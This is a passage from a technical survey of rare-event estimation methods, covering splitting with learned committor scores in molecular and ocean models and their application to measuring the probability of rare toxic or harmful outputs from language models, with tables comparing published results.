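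On the other hand, the most dramatic losses in these experiments come from events far rarer than most agent evaluations would try to measure. For the two queues with n = 6, the true probability is about 10^-4. Dean and Dupuis's formula then suggests that total queue length raises the relative mean square by a factor of only about 1.5^6, or 11, compared with 190,000 at n = 30. (The formula leaves out constant factors, so this is a rough figure.)

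The same problem could easily occur in agent tasks, because it requires only some difficult preparation that the score doesn't measure. In the software task, a run might spend 80 commands building a debugging tool before it passes its first milestone. If most successes come from such runs, the milestone count has the same defect as the shorter queue. Tracing the successes back to their entry states can reveal this. If those states are very unusual among all the arrivals at a milestone, the score probably omits something important.

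## Learned scores in molecular and climate simulation

Learned importance functions have been used longest in molecular and climate simulation. In molecular simulation, the rare event is usually a reaction, in which a molecule must reach its product form before returning to its starting form. In climate research, it may be a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that moves heat and salt through the ocean.

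Most of these systems have too many variables to compute the committor on a grid. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, estimate that computing it for a six-variable toy model of the atmosphere, with 100 grid points per variable, would take more than 11,000 days. Researchers therefore fit an approximate committor to simulated runs and use it as the score.

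### Ways to train a committor

The most direct method is regression on outcomes. The researcher labels every state in a run with 1 if the run went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, and trains a model to predict the label from the state. A model that minimises the average squared error predicts the average label at each state, which is the committor. If a model predicts a where the committor is q, then

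expected squared error = q(1-q) + (a-q)².

The term q(1-q) comes from chance and is the same for every model, so a researcher can compare two models on fresh runs without knowing q. Lucente and colleagues recommend the measure for that reason.

However, squared error gives little weight to the states that matter most in splitting. Predicting 1% where the committor is 0.01% adds about 0.0001 to the error, the same as predicting 51% where it is 50%. In the software task, the first mistake would move a state up two levels, while the second would hardly matter. Regression also can't learn anything from data in which every run failed, because all the labels are 0.

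Another method uses the fact that the committor's value at any state equals the average of its values one step later, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. For a molecule with known forces, this relation becomes a differential equation, and a researcher can train a neural network to satisfy it at chosen states without simulating complete runs. Those states must include the borders of the start and target regions. Otherwise, as Pigeon and colleagues point out, a network that gives the same output everywhere would satisfy the equation.

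The differential equation contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a network with many inputs. A version that needs less computation minimises the network's average squared slope between the two borders. It works only for processes that are statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, and the training states must occur in their long-run proportions. A simulation that samples states in those proportions stays near the start or the target nearly all the time, so it produces few states in between.

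Short simulations can replace the derivatives. The researcher runs the process briefly from many states and trains the network so that its output at each starting state matches its average output where the runs end. Most of these runs don't have to reach the target, because training passes information about success back to earlier states through chains of short transitions. The usual form of this method needs two independent runs from each state. With one run, the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end includes chance variation in where the run ended, and training would flatten the network's output to reduce that variation. Multiplying the differences from two independent runs avoids this, because the average of the product is the square of the average difference.

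Lucente and colleagues apply the same idea to recorded data, using an analogue Markov chain. For each recorded state, they find the 150 most similar ones, and the chain jumps with equal probability to any of the states that followed those. Solving a linear system then gives the chain's committor. Because the chain can cross between recorded paths where they come close, a state on a failed path gets a high value if it resembles a state on a successful one. In a two-dimensional test, the method's error was a third to a half that of regression on outcomes when the data contained at least four transitions (complete passages between the start and target regions). With only two or three transitions, neither method was clearly better.

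The best method depends on the system and the amount of data. Jacques-Dumas, van Westen and colleagues (2023) compared four methods on two small ocean models in *Data-driven methods to estimate the committor function in conceptual ocean models*. Analogue chains were very reliable on the simpler model but less robust on the more complex one. Neural networks trained by regression on outcomes did best when they had enough data.

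*Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) later closely approximated the committor on the more complex of these models, which describes wind-driven currents. It found two intermediate states where the system tends to linger, with committors of about 0.44 and 0.58. A run that reaches either state already has about an even chance of success. If the whole event is rare, nearly all the difficulty comes before these states, so using them as milestones would do little to break it into smaller steps, even though they look like natural choices.

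### The 2026 comparison of objectives and training data

Pigeon and colleagues review these methods and add a new one. In the molecular models they consider, each step moves the system by a known force plus a random push. The exact committor does not change on average along a run, so its change over a short run equals the sum of the random pushes, each multiplied by the committor's slope at that point. The simulation can record the pushes, and training reduces the difference between the learned committor's change and this sum. Since the pushes account for the chance variation, one run from each starting state is enough. The starting states can have any distribution that covers the relevant region.

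Pigeon and colleagues tested the objectives on the Müller–Brown potential, a standard two-dimensional landscape, where they could compute an accurate committor for comparison. For each objective, they trained 100 small networks and kept the one that did best on held-out data. With 16,000 training states in long-run proportions, the new objective was slightly more accurate than three older ones, including the one based on squared slope. With 160,000 states from short runs started uniformly across the landscape, it was clearly more accurate than the two-run method for the same amount of simulation, probably because the two-run method uses only the ends of each run, while the new one uses every state along it. They didn't fully tune the older methods, and they cautiously conclude that the quality is about the same for similar amounts of data.

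Training on the logarithm of the committor helped more consistently and lowered every error they measured. Ordinary error can be small even when the score is badly wrong near the start. One of their networks had a typical error of about two percentage points over states sampled in their long-run proportions, but its error in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of about eight in the committor.

Whatever the training objective, the data must cover the intermediate states that successful runs pass through, as well as the common states near the start and the target. On the Müller–Brown landscape, an ordinary simulation of 200,000 steps provided enough intermediate states. For a rarer event, an ordinary simulation would hardly ever visit them.

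### Learned scores in adaptive splitting

Lucente and colleagues used their learned committor as the score for adaptive splitting on the two-route landscape that Rolland and Simonnet had studied. The noise was strong enough for direct simulation to give a reliable reference value. They trained the score on one long simulation of 140,000 states that contained 21 transitions, and compared it with the two hand-made scores from Rolland and Simonnet's study.

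The standard deviation of the estimate, divided by the value that theory gives for the exact committor, was 1.12 for the learned score, 1.25 for the distance score and 1.40 for horizontal position. For the same accuracy, the distance score would therefore need about 25% more runs than the learned score, and horizontal position about 56% more. The learned score's advantage is modest, probably because the event wasn't very rare. Its average estimate also agreed with direct simulation once the population had at least 250 runs, while the averages from both hand-made scores still differed slightly from it.

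Learned scores did much better with more training data. With two transitions, the ratio averaged 1.6, worse than either hand-made score, and with eight or more it was close to 1.1. With six or fewer, a learned score was about equally likely to be better or worse than the hand-made ones, depending on which transitions were in the data.

The six-variable atmosphere model, in which the rare event is a switch from a steady eastward flow to a blocked, meandering one, gave similar results. A score trained on 38 transitions brought the ratio down to about 1.2. With very few transitions, the ratio was above 1.5 and could exceed that of a hand-made score based on one variable. The hand-made score's probability estimates were as accurate on average as the learned score's but had a larger spread, and it gave the wrong average duration for the transitions.

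These training sets came from direct simulation, which limits their use for rare events. For the software task, collecting 21 independent successes would take about 210,000 runs, and those runs would already give a naive estimate of p with a standard error of about 22%.

A learned score can also create ties. Averaging over nearest neighbours gives every state in a small region the same value, so many runs could have the same maximum score. Lucente and colleagues weight the neighbours by distance, which makes the score vary smoothly. This reduces the number of runs discarded at once and the risk of extinction.

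### Splitting and training in turn

When direct simulation produces no successes, splitting can supply them. The researcher alternates between the two tasks:

1. Run splitting with a crude score.
2. Collect all the runs, including the failures, and give each its weight from the splitting procedure, because copying makes advanced states more common than they would be naturally.
3. Train a new score on these runs.
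4. Run splitting again with the new score, and repeat until the score stops changing.

The crude score only has to guide some runs further than ordinary ones get. Data from those runs improve the score in the region they reached, and the next round can start from there.

Pigeon and colleagues tested this loop on a two-dimensional landscape where the route from start to target is Z-shaped. They built their first score from 20 short runs near the two ends, then ran splitting in both directions between start and target. For their process, the probability of returning is one minus the committor, so both directions provided training data for the same network. The loop converged after four rounds, with a final training set of 60,000 short runs of up to 400 steps each.

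They then compared the learned score with a numerically computed committor and with a hand-made score, the position along a straight line from start to target. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the success probability from ten splitting experiments with 100 runs each.

| Score | Start to target (× 10^-7) | Target to start (× 10^-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Position along a straight line | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
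| Learned committor | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Computed committor | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The landscape is symmetric, so the true probability is the same in both directions. The average estimate over the two directions is 5.5 × 10^-7 with the learned score and 5.3 × 10^-7 with the computed committor. The intervals for the learned score imply a standard error of 36% to 39% for a single experiment, close to the theoretical 38% for the exact committor. Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of this error, but the learned score appears to be close to ideal.

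The straight-line score gave estimates 16 and 57 times lower than the computed committor did, and its confidence intervals exclude the true value. It is a weak baseline, though, because a run on the correct route moves backwards by this measure on the middle stroke of the Z. A researcher who had seen the landscape would have chosen a different score. The experiment does show that the loop can find such a route without prior information about it.

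Another way to get the first successes is to make the problem harder in stages, which Menesch and colleagues do by gradually reducing the noise. They compared learned scores with a hand-made score, distance to the target, on three systems with 2, 5 and 10 variables and probabilities from about 10^-3 to 10^-9. The learned scores generally gave better accuracy for the same computing time when the event was very rare. Their advantage shrank as the number of variables increased, and they performed poorly on a rugged landscape. A simple method that divides the states into cells almost always beat logistic regression, although it was more prone to numerical problems.

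Jacques-Dumas, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm*, did this on a much larger scale. Their model divides the Atlantic into five boxes, and the rare event is a shutdown of the overturning circulation within 100 years, caused by random inflows of fresh water. They trained a score on 1,000 runs under conditions where a shutdown was certain. They then lowered the noise and the average inflow in small steps, using the score trained at each step as the starting point for the next. The score took time as an input, for the same reason that a score for the software task might include the number of commands left.

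The hand-made score used by Jacques-Dumas and colleagues was the fraction by which the circulation had weakened. For probabilities of at least 10^-6, estimates from the learned and hand-made scores were inconsistent in only 4.5% of the settings. Below 10^-6 this rose to 34.5%, and for the rarest events at low noise the learned score gave estimates that were far too low. They attribute this to errors that pass from one setting to the next and grow. Starting from an easy problem therefore works only over a limited range, even with many small steps.

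### Routes that the loop never finds

A learned score may not account for a route that is missing from its training data. Lucente and colleagues trained on a single transition in a landscape with two routes, and the resulting committor had the wrong structure. When they trained on two transitions, one by each route, the committor was roughly right.

The loop can make such a gap permanent. If the crude score favours one route, most of the successes in the first round use it. The new score then ranks states on that route highly, and may rank states on the other route near zero because every run that entered it failed. Splitting then discards runs on the other route early, so the next training set contains even fewer of them. Suppose the two routes have success probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, and the loop has learned only the second. Most experiments would then give an estimate of about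 0.00002, a fifth of the true total. With a fixed score, this is again apparent bias, because the estimate is still right on average.

The score can converge and still be wrong about one of the routes. Pigeon and colleagues stop the loop when two successive networks give similar scores to a set of states taken from successful runs. If all those runs took one route, the scores can match almost perfectly while both networks are wrong about the other route.

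*Relative Entropy Methods for the Approximation of Reactive Trajectories* provides a different check on an approximate committor. The method trains the approximation while using it to push runs towards the target, and estimates how far the distribution of these runs is from that of true successful runs. Researchers can use this estimate to compare two approximations without knowing the exact committor. But the estimate is an average over the runs that the approximation generates, so if these all follow one route, it doesn't reflect how badly the approximation describes the other route.

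Starting the loop several times from different crude scores improves the chance of finding a missing route. The scores must use different measures of progress, because changing only the random numbers would keep the same bias toward certain routes. A researcher can also reserve some copies for low-scoring states in the training rounds, where efficiency matters less than variety.

### Freezing the score before the final estimate

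The proof that splitting is unbiased requires a score that doesn't depend on how the current runs will end. A score trained on those same runs can violate this requirement. For example, suppose 1,000 runs reach milestone 2, each with a committor of 1%, and ten of them succeed. A large network could memorise the ten successful runs and give their states at milestone 2 a high score, although those states are no better than the other 990. If the evaluator then adds a level at that score, ten of the 1,000 runs pass it. Copies started from those ten states still succeed 1% of the time, so the estimated chance of success from milestone 2 is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, 100 times too low.

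The same network would be useless on fresh runs, but the estimate would still be correct on average. New runs would rarely match the memorised states, so most would cross the extra level only by succeeding. Freezing the score before starting fresh runs makes training errors add variance rather than bias, and more repetitions can reduce that variance.

Jacques-Dumas and colleagues instead updated their score during each experiment, using both the discarded runs and those that had reached the target, so the unbiasedness proof by Bréhier and colleagues doesn't cover their procedure. Updating the score this way may have contributed to the low estimates for very rare events, but they didn't separate its effect from that of the errors passed between settings.

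Freezing a score is also necessary to measure its quality. When every experiment trains its own score, the spread of the estimates mixes differences between scores with the random variation under each one. Jacques-Dumas and colleagues therefore froze 30 independently trained scores and ran the splitting 30 times with each, for a total of 900 experiments per setting.

Each round of the loop gives an unbiased estimate if it uses a fixed score trained only on previous rounds. The evaluator can then average the estimates from all rounds, as long as the number of rounds and their weights are set in advance. Later rounds should get more weight, since their scores are probably better. Choosing the weights after seeing the estimates could reintroduce bias, because a round that missed the main route may look the most precise.

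### What carries over to other systems

Regression on outcomes and training on short transitions require only recorded runs, so they could work for any process that an evaluator can restart from a saved state. The loop and the frozen score also apply to these processes for the same reason. The methods based on differential equations or random pushes don't apply, because they require a formula for how the state moves. Collecting training data in both directions doesn't work either, because an evaluator can't run an agent backwards.

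Representing the state is a harder problem. All the splitting experiments above used systems with at most ten variables, and the model received either the complete state or the few variables that mattered most. Even then, Menesch and colleagues found that the learned scores got worse as the number of variables grew. An analogue chain also needs a measure of similarity between states, and Lucente and colleagues warn that the choice of measure may be critical in high dimensions. Two agent runs, each with a long conversation and a directory of files, have no obvious measure of similarity.

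Physical models also follow fixed rules, so a trained score stays valid as long as the researcher uses the same model. A new version of an agent may have a different committor in every state. The old score would still give unbiased estimates, but it might rank the new agent's states poorly, so the evaluator would have to check the variance of the estimates again.

The amount of training data needed is probably the largest obstacle. The final training set for the Z-shaped landscape, a problem with only two variables, contained up to 24 million simulated steps. If each step were an agent command, that would equal 120,000 full runs of the software task. An evaluator with a few thousand runs couldn't train a score from scratch this way and would need to start with a model that can already judge progress.

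## Experiments on language-model text generation

Multilevel splitting is easy to apply to text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random with probabilities that depend only on the prompt and the text so far. The partial text is therefore the full state of the run and is easy to copy. The rare event is a property of the finished text, such as a toxic rating from a classifier. The committor of a partial text is the probability that the model will complete it into a text with that property.

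In 2026, several groups tried to estimate the probabilities of such events. Most fixed the prompt and studied the model's random choices as it writes. This is closer to the case of an agent that repeats the same task. Others fixed the output and asked how often a random input leads to it. The two kinds of probability aren't comparable, even for the same model.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

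Sequential Monte Carlo extends a set of partial texts in parallel and regularly resamples them, copying promising ones and dropping others. In the twisted form, a learned function called a twist scores how promising each partial text is and can also change the model's next-token probabilities. Weights correct the estimate for both the resampling and the changed probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models for properties that depend on the whole finished text.

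The ideal twist is the committor. Suppose a partial text has a committor of 0.1%, and a token that the model would pick with probability 1% raises it to 5%. The twisted model picks that token with probability 1% × 5%/0.1%, or 50%. If the twist is exact, every text ends in the rare event and the estimate has no variance. (The exact twist is as hard to find as the ideal importance function, since its value before the first token is p.)

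A twist has to be more accurate than an importance function because splitting uses only the order of the scores, while twisted resampling copies partial texts in proportion to their twist values. The square root of the committor, used as a twist, would therefore copy the best partial texts too rarely. According to *Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to other random processes, multiplying the twist at an intermediate step by a constant does not change the estimate, and any positive twist keeps the estimate unbiased.

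The same paper shows how to obtain the twist from a classifier. The classifier is trained to distinguish partial texts that led to the event from ordinary ones, with equal numbers of each. By Bayes's rule, a partial text with committor q is q/p times as common in the first group as in the second, so a perfect classifier gives it log odds of log q - log p, which is the logarithm of the committor shifted by a constant.

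Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the usual training needs texts in which the event happened, and that collecting them can itself be a rare-event problem. A half-trained twist may not help collect them. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that, in models that don't generate from left to right, using the learned twist from the start to collect training examples gave worse results, apparently because the early twist was so poor that the examples didn't match the target.

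Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng published a version with levels in August 2026, called adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a curriculum that trains the twist on texts with progressively higher classifier scores. For example, if toxic texts have a probability of 10^-5, training could start with the most toxic tenth of ordinary texts, which are easy to collect. A twist that makes these common should also produce more of the next, rarer group. The ocean researchers who started from an easy version of their problem used the same idea, and their errors grew from stage to stage, which could happen here too.

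Independent tests of the August method are lacking. Xun and colleagues excluded it from their benchmark because it requires a graded score for each text, and they give methods only a hit or a miss. (A hit is a text in which the event happens.)

### Learning from hits and misses alone

Xun and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and limited replies to 50 tokens. They studied 21 events that a simple text search can detect, such as the appearance of a swear word or a Chinese character. The events have probabilities from 10^-5 to 10^-1, which they estimated accurately by generating 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts. Each method has to build a sampler that produces the event at least 10% of the time, and the replies containing the event have to resemble those the model produces naturally.

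The baseline collected hits by naive sampling and then fine-tuned the model on them. None of the training methods from earlier work, including one that learns twists, was more efficient than this baseline. The earlier methods' worst results were mostly on the rarest events, where they found few hits to learn from.

The baseline isn't much help to someone who only wants the probability. In one comparison by Xun and colleagues, building a fine-tuned sampler that came fairly close to the natural distribution took about 3.7 million model calls. For an event with probability 10^-5, that many naive samples would contain about 37 hits, enough to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 16%.

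Zhao and colleagues also compared twist learning with fine-tuning on exact samples. Fine-tuning did as well or better, but they judged it less efficient. Xun and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to the training signal. Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning only with a twist that learned from graded scores, which give the twist something to learn from before the first hit. This advantage disappears when the signal is only hits and misses.

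### Scores from a model's hidden representations

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method from protein simulation that requires no training. It extends N partial texts with the unchanged model and, at fixed checkpoints, sorts them into bins. It then gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies and divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

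For example, suppose 1,000 partial texts start with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them land in an unusual bin, giving it a total weight of 0.01. If ten bins are occupied, the method makes 100 copies in this bin, each with a weight of 0.0001. The final estimate is the total weight of the hits. It is unbiased for any choice of bins, provided that the bins and the numbers of copies at each checkpoint depend only on what has happened up to then. Adaptive splitting has a similar condition.

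The bins don't need an order, unlike the values of an importance function, because the weighted ensemble only has to keep different kinds of partial text in separate bins so that no kind is lost.

Let π_b be the probability that the original model's text is in bin b at a checkpoint, and α_b the share of the copies that the bin receives. Let H_b be the variance of the committor at the next checkpoint among texts that start from the bin. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the checkpoint adds 1/N times

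C = Σ_b π_b² H_b / α_b

to the variance of the estimate. H_b combines the spread of committors within the bin with the chance variation before the next checkpoint.

According to the formula, using bins can decrease or increase C. Suppose one of ten bins contains 91% of all texts and each of the others contains 1%. If nearly all of the variance is in one of the rare bins, giving every bin a tenth of the copies makes C ten times smaller than allocating copies in proportion to each bin's probability. If H_b is the same in every bin, equal shares make C about eight times larger, because the common bin gets too few copies. The best shares are proportional to π_b √H_b, by the same reasoning as for the allocation of runs between levels, but H_b depends on the unknown committor.

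Liu and colleagues tested several scores on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The target event was a finished story that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. For the prompt in the table below, about a million naive samples gave an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. The simplest score was the classifier's rating of the partial story. The alternatives used the model's hidden representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The method grouped partial stories with similar representations and switched to the toxicity rating at the eighth checkpoint.

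| Method or score | Mean estimate (× 10^-5) | Standard deviation (× 10^-5) | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rating throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Layer 4, average over all tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layers 3 and final, latest token, then toxicity | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
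| Layer 3, latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.62 |

The paper reports 40 experiments for each method, each using 14,336 samples. Efficiency is the variance of a naive estimate from 14,336 samples divided by the variance of the method's estimates. Liu and colleagues report it for their own five versions, and the last two figures come from the same calculation. Activation steering, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), changes the model's internal values to make harmful output more likely, then corrects for the change by weighting the samples.

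The two best representation scores were therefore about twice as efficient as naive sampling, and more than five times as efficient as the toxicity rating alone. The likely reason is that a story that will turn toxic usually contains nothing toxic in its first few words, so the rating can't distinguish it from other stories. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hidden representations can predict properties of the reply at that stage. The rating becomes informative later in the story, which is why they switch to it.

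Splitting with the toxicity rating as the score seldom gave an estimate of zero, whereas naive sampling with the same budget would do so 84% of the time. The paper reports that 97.3% of the final samples with this score were hits, but the variance of the estimates was more than twice that of naive sampling. Most experiments with this score probably gave estimates that were too low while a few gave very high ones, another case of apparent bias. An evaluator who looked only at the number of hits would have chosen the wrong score.

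The paper ranks the methods mainly by how far their average estimates are from the reference value, with errors from 1% to 73%. This ranking means little because the reference is based on about 13 hits, which gives it a standard error of 28%, and every average in the table is compatible with it. The standard deviations are better evidence, but a few large estimates can dominate them. Liu and colleagues also selected these representation scores from a larger set of layers and switching points, so the best results may partly reflect luck. Across prompts, they found the average over all tokens in the final layer comparatively reliable.

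A twofold gain is also small compared with the theoretical gain. With ideal levels and identical entry states, splitting at this probability would need about 400 times fewer starts than naive sampling. Some of that gain may be unattainable with any score. If a single unlikely word makes a harmless story toxic, the committor stays low until the word appears, and no earlier partial text is much more likely than the others to lead to a toxic story.

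Liu and colleagues estimate C at each checkpoint from the hits that descend from each partial text. At most checkpoints, the estimate was much lower with the representation scores than with the toxicity rating. Random bins had the largest variance, but their estimate was zero because most of those experiments had no hits. The estimate can therefore compare scores whose runs reach the event, but it can't identify a score whose runs miss it.

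### A larger model and more common events

The same paper also reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model trained to refuse harmful requests. The event was a reply to a harmful request that an automatic evaluator scored above a threshold. The results for each method come from five experiments of 1,024 samples each.

| Category | Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Activation steering | Toxicity or harm rating alone | Representations, then rating |
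|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

The representation score came closest in all three categories. However, these events are common enough to count directly, and the table has no naive baseline with the same budget. Based on the reported spread, the representation score was about 0.9 times as efficient as naive sampling for disinformation, 0.6 times for hate and harassment, and five times for illegal goods. Five experiments are too few to measure these ratios well, but the ratios suggest that the method is more efficient than naive sampling only when the event is rare.

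Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was clearly worse than naive sampling here. It produced no hits for illegal goods in any of its five experiments, while 5,120 naive samples would contain about 13.

The representation score requires the model's internal representations, which companies often don't provide. Liu and colleagues suggest using representations from a separate text model instead. The estimate would still be unbiased, but nobody knows yet how much this would raise its variance.

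### Changing the event afterwards

An evaluator may revise the definition of the event after the runs finish, for example because a new policy counts more texts as harmful. Liu and colleagues simulated such a change by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 without generating new stories. For the prompt they used, the lower threshold raised the event's true probability from 4.39 × 10^-5 to 2.89 × 10^-4.

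At the original threshold, the estimate from twisted sequential Monte Carlo was within 8% of the reference, and the one from activation steering was within 4%. At the lower threshold, their estimates were 61% and 58% too low, respectively. The weighted ensemble remained accurate. With the score from layer 4, it gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10^-4, an error of about 1%. With the toxicity rating alone, its estimate was 14% too high.

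The difference arises because the methods generate different texts. A sampler trained for the original event concentrates on texts above the original threshold. An ideal sampler would never produce a text that only the new definition includes, but a real one may occasionally produce such texts and give them very large weights. Its estimate can therefore be right on average even though nearly every experiment misses them. The weighted ensemble uses the original model throughout and keeps copies in every occupied bin, including those with low ratings, so its final population also contains texts between the two thresholds.

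Adaptive splitting should be able to do the same if the evaluator keeps the discarded runs and their weights, because its unbiasedness theorem covers any bounded average over all runs. The test was easy, though, because the new event contained the old one, was more common, and used the same classifier. The estimate would still be unbiased for a different kind of event, but the bins might not help find runs where it occurs.

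### Loss of diversity

Resampling reduces the number of separate histories in the population. If a method resamples 100 partial texts 20 times, drawing each copy at random with replacement, the 100 final texts descend on average from only about nine of the originals, even when all the weights are equal. Unequal weights reduce the number further. Because many of the final texts share an opening, they provide much less information about the event than 100 independent texts would.

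The standard warning sign is a low effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* used sequential Monte Carlo to solve mathematics problems and found that a severe collapse in this number strongly predicted failure. The method of drawing the copies made little difference. Drawing them more evenly would prevent the loss in the example with equal weights, so most of the collapse probably came from very unequal weights.

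The same thing can happen without resampling. Yang and colleagues describe how training a model to produce a rare event can concentrate it on a few texts that are easy to find. If h is the expected number of hits from the changed model and r its chance of a hit, their variance formula can be written as

relative variance = (1 - r + χ²)/h,

where χ² measures how unevenly the changed model covers the event's texts compared with the original. If it covers them in the right proportions, χ² is zero and a hundred hits are enough for a standard error below 10%. If it misses a common type of hit, χ² can be enormous even though nearly every sample is a hit. A batch of samples usually can't show this, because the missing texts don't appear in it.

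In the same PosteriorBench comparison, the fine-tuned sampler had a divergence of 3.1 from the natural distribution of hits, and a sampler based on a selected system prompt had a divergence of 25.1. A divergence of D implies that χ² is at least e^D - 1. With 1,000 hits, the fine-tuned sampler would therefore have a standard error of at least about 15%, while no realistic number of samples from the prompt-based sampler would be enough for a reliable estimate.

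### Score-guided sampling that found nothing

Yang and colleagues tested several older methods as baselines for their own. One came from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which studied unusual values of a readability index in stories from a TinyStories model. This method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, changes part of a finished text and accepts or rejects the change according to a score. It repeats this with several strengths of preference for high scores, then combines the samples to give probabilities under the original model.

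Yang and colleagues report that this method worked for moderately frequent events but found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10^-5. They attribute this to local changes rarely leading from one group of texts to a very different one. If no acceptable text lies between an ordinary reply and a hit, the chain stays among ordinary replies however long it runs. Another baseline, which repeatedly selects the best samples and shifts the sampler towards them, could fail even with an informative score.

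The paper's own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a changed copy of the model to produce the event and weights the samples to correct for the change. A separate signal, such as the probability the model gives to relevant tokens, guides the training. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion, for more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9. For events that depend on the presence of particular tokens and have probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples each, 95% of estimates for events below 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value.

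The failed methods were baselines in a paper that proposes a competing method, and another group might have tuned them better. But the comparison does point to a real limit of resampling, which can only copy texts that the model has already started to write. Gradient training can raise the probability of a token that has never appeared in a sample, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step.

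### Studies of random inputs

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply adaptive splitting to the model's activations, the internal numbers that an input produces. The rare event is an input causing the model to output a particular rare token. The method copies the activations whose scores pass a threshold, then moves the copies in small random steps guided by the gradient of the score. Such steps aren't possible in text because words have no intermediate values between them.

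The method draws activations from a probability distribution, G, and estimates the probability of the event under G. This equals the probability for real inputs only if G matches the activations that real inputs produce. The match has to be good where the rare event happens, but a sample of ordinary inputs contains almost no data there. More splitting runs would make the estimate under G more precise but wouldn't correct a mismatch between G and the real activations. Splitting on generated text avoids this problem because the language model itself defines the distribution.

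Two other studies build on subset simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines its intermediate events by severity. Its method, RARETRAP, collects prompts and replies, uses these samples to set the next severity threshold, and continues until the threshold reaches the boundary of the target behaviour. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works with embeddings, which represent content as lists of numbers. Like any method with score thresholds, both need a quantity that changes gradually between harmless and harmful cases.

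Rules can also define intermediate events. *LatticeBridge* (2026) generates structured sequences with a small recurrent network and scores each partial sequence by its transitions in an automaton, a formal model of which sequences are acceptable. This scoring resembles a milestone list. At scheduled checkpoints, the method copies the best partial sequences. It returns the best acceptable sequence it found and does not estimate how often the network produces acceptable sequences.

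### Why the results differ

The studies of random outputs report anything from no hits at all to an 800-fold gain:

| Study | Probabilities | What guides the sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, toxic stories | about 10^-5 | Hidden representations, then toxicity rating | About 2 times as efficient as naive |
| Liu and colleagues, harmful replies | 0.25% to 3.8% | Hidden representations, then harm rating | About 0.6 to 5 times as efficient |
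| Angell and colleagues | about 10^-4 | Changed internal values | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive |
| Yang and colleagues, own method | 10^-7 to 10^-9 | Token-based signal, used through gradients | Over 800 times as efficient |
| Yang and colleagues, Markov chain baseline | below 10^-5 | Score on finished texts | No hits |
| Xun and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-1 | Hits and misses only | No earlier training method beat fine-tuning |

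The range of gains is partly due to differences in how rare the target event is. A method whose computation grows slowly as the event gets rarer will show a much larger gain over naive sampling at a probability of 10^-8 than at 10^-5. Even with a gain of 800 at 10^-8, the method needs as much computation as 125,000 naive samples for each expected hit.

The type of event also matters. An event that depends on whether a token appears can happen in a single step, so a resampling method may be unable to distinguish most of the partial texts before it. A gradient can act directly on that token's probability. Toxicity may build up over several sentences, which leaves more for a score to measure. None of the studies compares gradients with hidden-representation bins on the same events, so it is not known which works better for which kinds of event.

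Angell and colleagues' result conflicts most directly with the others. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, while the stories experiment implies that their method is 0.62 times as efficient as naive sampling. The models, prompts and events differ, and a competing group ran the method in the stories experiment. Xun and colleagues found that the success of steering depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, which could explain both results. Angell and colleagues' claim is also modest in absolute terms. They say that 500 samples can estimate a probability near 10^-4. With a 20-fold gain, those would be equivalent to 10,000 naive samples, which would contain about one hit.

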